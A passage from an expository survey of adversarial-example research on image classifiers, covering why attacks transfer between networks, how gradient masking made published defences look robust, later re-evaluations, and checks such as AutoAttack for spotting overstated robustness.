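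They also split ResNet-34's gradient at one image into the averaged gradient and a perpendicular remainder. Small changes to the image in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged gradient also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large change along the remainder did not. *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020) reports consistent results for other models.

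### Attacks with and without averaging

Wu and colleagues next compared success rates on ImageNet, with a budget of 15 levels. The ordinary multi-step attack took 100 steps of one level. The averaged version took 5 steps of five levels with 20 noisy samples at each, so both computed 100 gradients. Averaged FGSM also used 20 samples, compared with one gradient for ordinary FGSM. These are some of the results:

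| Source → target | FGSM | Averaged FGSM | Multi-step | Averaged multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 34.4% | 66.7% | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 36.8% | 61.5% | 42.9% | 72.6% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 54.2% | 84.6% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 18.7% | 46.4% | 16.7% | 41.6% |

Averaging raised the success rate for all 20 pairs of networks tested, in both single-step and multi-step attacks. The multi-step comparison also changed the number and size of the steps, but a test on CIFAR-10 kept these fixed. In that test, averaging raised the success rate of ResNet-20 attacks on a DenseNet from 85.9% to 97.6%. It barely helped when the source was LeNet, a much less accurate network, perhaps because LeNet's gradient shares little with the other networks' gradients for averaging to recover.

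This is good evidence that local fluctuations reduce transfer, but it doesn't show that they cause FGSM to transfer better than a multi-step attack. In fact, FGSM usually transferred worse. In a separate test, a multi-step attack with 5 steps of five levels transferred better than FGSM on 22 of 30 pairs. All eight exceptions were transfers from a VGG network to a ResNet or DenseNet. Even with 100 steps of one level, which should follow fluctuations much more closely, the multi-step attack transferred better on 14 of 20 pairs.

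Fluctuations do not explain the exceptions well either. If FGSM transfers better from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 because small steps follow VGG-19's fluctuations, averaging should shrink its lead, but the lead grew from 2.0 to 4.8 points. Averaging over twenty samples may have left some of the fluctuations in place, but something else about VGG networks probably contributes.

In targeted attacks on groups of source models, Wu and colleagues found that longer runs transferred worse than shorter ones when the budget was 20 levels and each step was five. They suggest overfitting from many small steps only as a possible explanation for this one result. Steps of about 15 levels worked best, and at that size, taking more steps improved transfer.

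### Overfitting, similarity and smoothness

Kurakin and colleagues had suggested a broader explanation, that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's particular weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* draws a similar conclusion because attacks nearly always succeed more often on the source model than on others. It proposes an attack that adjusts an existing adversarial example using the source network's intermediate layers.

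The fluctuation account is one version of this explanation, but an attack could also overfit to a smooth feature that only one network uses. Such overfitting can therefore make longer attacks transfer worse even from a perfectly smooth source. Averaging over several source networks could remove such a feature, but averaging over noisy images would not. This kind of overfitting also fits the VGG results, in which multi-step attacks transferred extremely well between VGG networks but poorly from them to other designs, with or without averaging.

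Noise averaging can still help when an attack combines several source models. Wu and colleagues attacked three ResNets together and tested the resulting images on DenseNet-121. Averaging over noise raised the share of images whose correct class was outside the top five predictions from 43.0% to 75.5%. The three ResNets had similar designs, so they may have shared features that DenseNet-121 lacked.

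Transfer could also fail because the two models' gradients have too little in common, but this would hurt single-step and multi-step attacks alike, so it doesn't explain why single-step perturbations sometimes transfer better. Wu and Zhu object to this explanation because gradient similarity is symmetric and transfer is not. Their multi-step perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, but those from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%.

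Some of that asymmetry could arise because one target is easier to fool than the other, but DenseNet-121 was not especially hard to fool. Perturbations from ResNet-18 succeeded on 49.2% of images, so VGG-13 was a poor source for it. The objection also applies to the fluctuation account, because private fluctuations lower the cosine by the same amount whichever model is the source.

*TRS* (2021), a method for training groups of models that resist transfer, shows why dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer. Two rugged models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries stay close together, so the same perturbation can cross both. The method therefore trains models to have perpendicular gradients and smooth losses.

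*TRS* also proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer, of the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs. A less smooth model lowers C and raises k. The bound is useful mainly for identifying which factors affect transfer. Even with favourable values of C = 1 and k = 1.4, it is negative at S = 0.2, so it guarantees nothing at the similarities that Wu and colleagues measured.

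In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained source models with different perturbation budgets. As the budget grew, transfer first improved, then got worse. They attribute this to a trade-off between smoothness and similarity. Training with a larger budget makes the source's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but it also makes the source's gradients less like those of an ordinary target.

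Neither smoothness nor similarity alone explains this rise and fall, because larger training budgets should keep helping if only smoothness mattered, and even small ones should hurt if only similarity mattered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial examples shift the training data away from ordinary images. Four common ways of altering training images or labels also reduced similarity and made transfer worse. One of them, label smoothing, did so even though it made the loss smoother.

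This trade-off explains why a smoother source model isn't always a better one, but it concerns how to train the source, so it doesn't directly explain why one step might transfer better than many. Noise averaging has a similar limit. Wu and colleagues found that success fell when σ was too large. But averaging doesn't change the source's weights, so it more cleanly tests the harm done by local fluctuations.

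*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* revisits Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples transfer because networks are nearly linear. Removing some of the source model's non-linearity improved transfer, as expected if the shared part of the gradient is also more linear. ZERO Lab's *Adversarial Transferability* reports a related finding, that perturbations transfer less well when their parts interact more strongly. A linear model would have no such interactions, because each pixel contributes independently of the others.

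### How multi-step attacks came to transfer well

Momentum is the simplest remedy. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attacker keeps a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁) ).

With a momentum decay factor of μ = 1, every earlier gradient counts equally. Components that keep changing sign cancel, while steady ones add up, so momentum averages over the attack's path instead of over random noise. It should also push more pixel values to the edge of the perturbation budget, which could improve transfer by itself. The momentum attack won both attack contests in the 2017 competition.

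Wu and colleagues compared momentum with noise averaging, using five steps for both. The success rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 was 28.4% with momentum, 44.7% with averaging and 60.9% with both. This was one of the pairs on which FGSM had beaten the plain multi-step attack, by 19.1% to 15.9%. Those earlier figures came from a different random sample of images, but the gains are large enough to reverse the ordering. Averaging used 20 times as many gradients as momentum, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging is better for a fixed amount of computation.

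Input diversity works similarly. Before computing each gradient, the attacker randomly transforms the image, for example by resizing it. A perturbation that raises the loss under many transformations is less likely to depend on the source's exact response to one image. Conversely, Wu and colleagues found that perturbations made with noise averaging survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than ordinary ones, although the attack had used none of these transformations.

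Later attacks combined these ideas. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, adjust each gradient before adding it to the momentum. With input transformations and several source models, their attack averaged a 90.1% success rate against nine defences. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports an average success rate of 94.6% against three adversarially trained models. Zhu et al. (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, use gradients from around the image to correct the attack's direction, and shrink the steps when the direction fluctuates. Their perturbations fooled commercial image classifiers from Tencent 68.7% of the time and from Baidu 64.8% of the time.

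Researchers were still developing transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026, including some on vision transformers that suppress the parts of the gradient that depend on features specific to the source. These attacks are based on the idea that overfitting to the source is a main obstacle to transfer. Success rates from different papers can't be ranked together because the models, budgets and choice of images vary. The choice of images alone can have a large effect. In the experiment with two copies of Inception v3, the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM went from one point to ten when only images that fooled the source were counted.

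## How much claimed robustness turned out to be gradient masking?

Nobody has measured how much claimed robustness was due to gradient masking across all published defences. The closest thing to a full count covers nine papers from one 2018 conference, and seven of the nine defences relied on gradients that misled the attacker. Later re-evaluations found more cases, but also many defences whose apparent robustness had other causes.

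### The first cases

Some of the earliest evidence of gradient masking came from transferred perturbations. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers they could only query. They trained a substitute network using the target's outputs as labels, computed FGSM perturbations on the substitute and tried them on the target. They used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and argued that such defences only hide the directions in which the model is sensitive.

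One target was a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15. At an attack budget of 0.3, FGSM computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10% of the time, while perturbations computed on the substitute succeeded 39% of the time. Training the classifier with a budget of 0.3 instead removed the substitute's advantage.

Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a temperature T during training before converting them to probabilities. The trainer fits one network at, say, T = 100, trains a second at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and then runs the second at T = 1. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation resisted both FGSM and the attack they had originally tested it against. But FGSM perturbations from a substitute network fooled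 distilled networks at every temperature that Papernot and colleagues tried.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why earlier attacks on distilled networks had failed. A distilled network learns much larger logits so that it can give confident answers despite the division by the temperature T. The absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. A lead of 5 for the correct logit becomes a lead of about 500, which saturates the loss, so the loss surface around the image is flat rather than rugged and the computed gradient vanishes.

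Distillation had reduced the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels to about 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T before computing the gradient and simplified the attack's rule for choosing pixels. The attack then made the network give the wrong answer they had chosen for 96.4% of images. It succeeded for 86% on an ordinary network, but the comparison is not quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Their paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three more attacks that always succeeded on both kinds of network.

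### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine that claimed white-box robustness. They attacked each of the nine within the limits set by its paper, using 100 to 10,000 steps.

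"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found obfuscated gradients in seven. The paper uses this term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training.

| Defence | Images | Problem with the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
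| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly stochastic | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
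| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

The perturbation budget was 0.031, or about 8/255, for most of these defences and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. Attacks on the input transformations and Defense-GAN had an ℓ2 limit instead. Athalye and colleagues counted six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both train on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove either paper's claims. But a defence can be weak without masking gradients. The paper on cascade adversarial training, for example, claimed only 16% accuracy under attack.

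Local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed, is an unusual case because its creators had proposed it as a way to detect and study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without repairing its gradient. They made adversarial examples that an undefended classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector classified 97% of them as harmless.

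### Repairing the gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect. For example, thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel almost never changes this code, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere, and it does not exist where the code jumps.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the real defence to get the prediction but uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Many defences pass the image through a function g that returns nearly the same image, then give the result to a classifier with loss L. The simplest substitute for g is to leave the image unchanged, which gives

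∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

Suppose g rounds a pixel down to the nearest tenth and the loss rises with the rounded value. At 0.35 the true derivative is zero, so an ordinary gradient attack doesn't move the pixel. BPDA instead uses the slope of the loss at the rounded value, 0.3. With steps of 0.03, it moves the pixel to 0.38 and then 0.41, where the rounded value jumps to 0.4 and the loss rises.

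The thermometer encoding paper had reported 50% accuracy under its own attack. BPDA reduced this to 1% with half the budget. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. The network had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. Expectation over transformation averages the gradients over these choices, which works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network.

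Random resizing and padding changes an image's size and position before it is classified. There are 12,528 possible patterns, and the defense's creators had said an attack over a larger set of them would be computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation only has to sample from the patterns. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

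Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence repeats a computation many times. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Reparameterisation avoids the repeated stages by searching only among inputs that they would leave unchanged. If g is the function the stages compute together, the attacker writes the input as x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z.

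Reparameterisation would have defeated an ideal version of Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator could produce. But the real Defense-GAN finds the closest image only approximately, and it changed these examples enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. BPDA did better, succeeding 45% of the time. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, so reparameterisation did not break either defence as built.

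Few of these problems clearly involve a rugged surface. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines masking broadly enough to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction. Vanishing gradients belong to the first group. Thermometer encoding produces a staircase with flat steps, so its gradient is usually zero instead of misleading. Randomness can make a surface look rugged when its average is smooth. Local intrinsic dimensionality is closer to a rugged surface, because its gradient is correct only until the input's nearest neighbours change. Exploding gradients may also occur on rugged surfaces, since a computation that greatly magnifies small differences can make the gradient change direction quickly.

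### Logit pairing

A network with no random or discontinuous parts can also learn a rugged loss surface. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version, and claimed the best robustness yet on ImageNet. They also proposed methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

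In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its claimed accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255 was 27.9%, but ordinary PGD run for up to 1,000 steps reduced it to 0.6%. Going from 20 steps to 100 had already lowered accuracy considerably. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss and found that close to the image it was sometimes bumpier and lower than in an ordinary network. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released.

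Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own networks with all three methods. These are some of the accuracies on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same, best of 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
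| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The two low-compute methods gave almost no real robustness. Plots of their loss surfaces showed many local peaks, and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Restarts helped much more here than against the front ends that Boytsov and colleagues trained, so the starting point must have mattered more on these surfaces.

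Adversarial logit pairing did much better, at least on small images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this small advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their attack lowered the accuracy of another network released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 3.6%.

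### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and found stronger attacks on all of them. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Claimed accuracy | After re-evaluation | Main fault in the original test |
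|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winner-Takes-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Jumps in the loss surface |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Unstable arithmetic |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 57% | 43.9% | Failure to average over randomness |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | Steps too few and too small |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Unsuitable attack objective |

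The k-Winner-Takes-All defence is the clearest case of a rugged loss surface, and its designers made it that way on purpose to invalidate the gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction by up to 0.1% of the pixel range, the gap between the top two logits jumped from one level to another. Their attack smoothed the surface with 20,000 random perturbations per step. Eustratiadis and colleagues had used only 16, and their attack left 30.7% accuracy after 100 steps. The two groups may have attacked different networks, but much of that remaining accuracy was probably due to gradient masking too.

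The defence based on error-correcting codes trains many two-way classifiers and combines their answers. It also applies an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel mathematically but make the computed gradient unstable. Removing such operations was an important part of the attack. This is gradient masking, but it can be explained without a rugged loss surface.

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to make different predictions, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no sign that it masked gradients. The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding another one reduced accuracy to zero.

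Several of the other failures involved defences that try to detect adversarial examples. One adds noise to an input and checks how much the logits change. Standard attacks produced examples that were either unusually sensitive to noise or classified with unusually high confidence, so the detector caught many of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that gave the image the same logits as an ordinary image of another class. When they also averaged over the defence's noise, the attack evaded the detector every time. The original attacks had optimised the wrong objective, so a perfect gradient would not have helped.

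Sorting all thirteen defences by cause of failure takes some judgement. In about five, the main cause was jumps, unstable computations or unaveraged randomness. A sixth, which trains with an unusual loss, gave poor gradients for cross-entropy but good ones for its own loss. The original tests overstated the robustness of the other seven mainly because they used unsuitable objectives, stopped too early or did not attack the whole defence.

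These counts do not show that masking became less common after 2018. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out those they expected to fail in the same way. Seven out of nine is a better estimate of how common masking was, but it covers only defences from one conference in one year that claimed white-box robustness without proof.

A defence may still provide some robustness after its original claim is broken. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step from the attack. They concluded that the network had learned some robustness. But an adversarially trained network kept 43.9% accuracy with mixup inference and 42.5% without it, so nearly all of its robustness came from the training.

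### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere" claimed high robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Its defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and reads class scores from several layers of the network. To combine the scores, CrossMax subtracts the largest ones across classes and layers, then uses the third-highest remaining score for each class. Large perturbations designed to make the network predict a class such as "cat" also looked somewhat like that class to people, which researchers had previously observed in robust networks.

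Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface covered in spikes. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, although it still had a large local minimum. Averaging over the randomness also removed most of the spikes. They then strengthened the attack in stages, each including the changes before it:

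| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a simple average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, other step counts and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a similar one reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The tests used only 100 images, so small differences could be noise, but the overall fall is far too large to be chance.

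Most of the visible spikes came from randomness, yet replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy more than the first round of averaging did. CrossMax did not necessarily cause more of the masking, because each change's effect depends on the changes made before it, and the last stage included more averaging.

Re-evaluations can also be wrong. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the permitted size, which Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

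### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds noise to an input image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation too. The noise removal can take dozens of steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on such defences to this memory use, vanishing or exploding gradients, and randomness.

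Early evaluations of diffusion-based purification used approximate gradients. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared one such method, BPDA, with an attack that used the full gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the GDMP purifier's accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% under the full-gradient attack. BPDA had exposed gradient masking in 2018, but here it was the weaker attack and made a defence look robust. The main error was in how evaluators computed the gradient, so these results are not evidence of a rugged loss surface.

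The tests of another purifier, DiffPure, had the same problem. *ADBM* (2024) reports that DiffPure's original evaluation used a flawed approximation, and that later attempts to correct it were insufficient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes the exact gradient by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest, which saves memory but takes longer.

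Compute requirements still limit these tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with averaging because full gradients were too computationally demanding. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) computes exact gradients through the diffusion steps and also checks whether its attack had finished by extending it on 20 web pages. This lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. With so few pages, the true drop for the second purifier could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 30 points.

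### Masking that depends on the random seed

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, minimises

cross-entropy on the original image + β × (the largest divergence between the predictions for the original and perturbed images).

This resembles adversarial logit pairing, because both penalise differences between a network's outputs on the two images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

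| Run | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% | 24.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% | 12.2% |

The unstable network looks more robust than the regular one under PGD but has only half its accuracy under AutoAttack. A researcher who trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD score could therefore select for gradient masking. Only the unstable network had a highly rugged loss surface.

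Li and colleagues classified a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square, which uses no gradients. Seven of ten runs were unstable with β = 3 and 256 images per batch. All ten were unstable with β = 1, and none with β = 6. Some runs recovered during training without intervention.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) had reported that neither TRADES nor Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training masks gradients. Both findings can be true if the earlier tests used networks from stable runs. Whether TRADES masks gradients depends on the settings and the seed, so evaluators have to test each trained network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of masking in two other training methods, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

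### Can AI systems do the re-evaluations?

Experts can examine only a few defences this closely. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested in *AutoAdvExBench* whether language models could do this work. Their agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises.

These results are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. A reliable agent could test every defence published in a given year, which would give a much better estimate of how common gradient masking is than a few selected cases can.

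## Which tests distinguish a robust model from a rugged loss surface?

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of expert time, so evaluators need quicker ways to tell whether a reported robust accuracy is too high. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, which are results that should not occur if a gradient-based attack is working properly. They added that the list might miss some cases of gradient masking.

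### Comparing attacks with each other

The loss surface may be rugged if a single-step attack such as FGSM fools the model more often than a multi-step attack such as PGD. A multi-step attack can reach any point that a single-step attack can, and can also correct its direction along the way. If FGSM does better, PGD has missed adversarial examples that FGSM found, most likely because it stopped at a local peak.

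PGD normally beats FGSM, so seeing this order is little evidence that a model's gradients are reliable. It also occurs after catastrophic overfitting, when the gradient at the image is badly misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* therefore also treats a model as suspect if it is much more accurate under FGSM than under stronger attacks. In its tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 scored 77.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, both at 8/255. But an undefended ResNet-18 scored 43.0% and 0.0%, so a large gap shows only that FGSM is a poor attack on that model.

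A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is also a warning sign. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so knowing more should never lead to a worse result. If the black-box attack succeeds more often within the same budget, the gradient-based attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

One common black-box attack is SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It changes every pixel at once by a small amount c, up or down at random, and compares the loss with that of the opposite change:

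estimated gradient = average of [ (L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)) / (2c) ]·v, with each entry of v equal to +1 or −1 at random.

SPSA replaces the gradient with an estimate averaged over m random samples. On a linear loss with n inputs, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/(m + n)), which is only 0.28 for a CIFAR-10 image and 256 samples. SPSA is therefore much weaker than PGD on a smooth surface, and can find fewer adversarial examples than PGD even when PGD misses many.

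Like other attacks that estimate slopes, SPSA gets stuck on ripples if its sampling distance c is too small. The Square attack can jump over small ripples because it makes large changes to the input and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* ran SPSA and PGD on six networks that it classed as masking their gradients. At 8/255, PGD was the stronger attack on four, where the masking mainly affected FGSM. SPSA was stronger by half a percentage point on the other two, and by two points on a PGD-trained network that the paper did not class as masked. The reported percentages suggest samples of only 100 or 200 images, so leads this small could be due to chance.

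Evaluators should also compare attacks image by image, because average accuracies can hide this warning sign. Suppose PGD fools 40 images out of 100 and Square fools 35, but PGD failed on 10 of those 35. PGD fools more images overall, yet it missed adversarial examples for at least 10 images.

### Random search and larger budgets

If a gradient-based attack finds no adversarial example for an image, random sampling should not find one either. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of them fools the model, the gradient-based attack has failed on that image.

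We should expect a random search to find no adversarial examples, even on an undefended model. For a linear score with 3,072 equally weighted inputs, FGSM shifts the score about 55 times as far as a typical random perturbation of the same size. The best of 100,000 random perturbations shifts it only about 4.4 times as far as a typical one, or about 8% as far as FGSM.

Another check removes the perturbation limit. The attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so the model must give them all the same answer. That answer is wrong for about 90% of a balanced test set with ten classes, and the attacker can replace the remaining images with pictures of something else. Adversarial examples therefore exist for every image, and any accuracy above zero means the attack is failing. But this check can miss masked gradients, because an attack may succeed at large distances and still fail within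 a small limit. Of the six networks with masked gradients in the 2022 study, only one kept any accuracy under unlimited PGD, and it kept 4.0%.

The remaining warning sign is that a larger budget does not increase the attack's success. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best attack can't do worse at the larger budget, and it should usually do much better. In the 2022 study, doubling the budget lowered accuracy under PGD by 26 to 34 percentage points for nine published defences without signs of masking. It lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 for Feature Scatter, the two published defences with such signs. Both would pass a test that only checks whether accuracy falls.

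Accuracy can also stay flat as the attack budget grows because the model is robust. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel to black or white, and the test images contain only those two colours. Changing pixels by less than half their range then has no effect, so accuracy stays the same up to that budget.

### Why passing all five proves nothing

Four of the five checks compare one attack with another or with itself at a different budget. If all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, these four checks will not detect it. The remaining check, which removes the perturbation limit, has a known correct answer, but it concerns a much easier problem.

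Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training for all five signs, and their claims held up in the 2018 re-evaluation. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports that two other defences, Feature Scatter and the related AvMixup, generally pass these tests but fail against the paper's own attack, which uses a second network's outputs to guide the search. On CIFAR-100, 100 steps of PGD left Feature Scatter with 42.0% accuracy and AvMixup with 43.2%, while 50 steps of the paper's attack left them with 1.1% and 1.9%.

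However, whether Feature Scatter passes depends on which attacks the evaluator compares. In the same paper, the black-box Square attack reduced the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy to 24.7%, while a white-box attack with the ordinary cross-entropy loss reduced it only to 44.8%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed set of attacks that evaluators could run without tuning. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

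- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
- APGD-DLR uses the same method with a different loss, which divides the correct logit's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant therefore has no effect on it.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square needs no gradients.

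*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) summarises the 2020 results as a significant drop in accuracy for many models that had seemed reliable. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard in benchmarks such as RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

The four attacks can give very different results on one defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* ran each of them separately on Feature Scatter, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers:

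| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.2% | 44.8% | 24.5% |
| APGD-DLR | 48.9% | 3.0% | 20.2% |
| FAB | 40.8% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Square | 59.1% | 24.7% | 65.7% |

No single attack was the strongest on all three. Some papers, such as the one by Yadav and colleagues, give results for APGD-CE alone but call it AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-100 network above, doing so would overstate robust accuracy by more than 40 points.

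In the tests reported in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, AutoAttack's FAB and Square attacks largely failed when the model added random noise to every input. AutoAttack also can't adapt to an unusual defence such as "Ensemble everything everywhere", because its attacks are fixed in advance.

### Looking at the loss surface

A plot of the loss can show ruggedness directly. The usual method is to choose two directions u and v, then draw the height of

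L(x + a·u + b·v)

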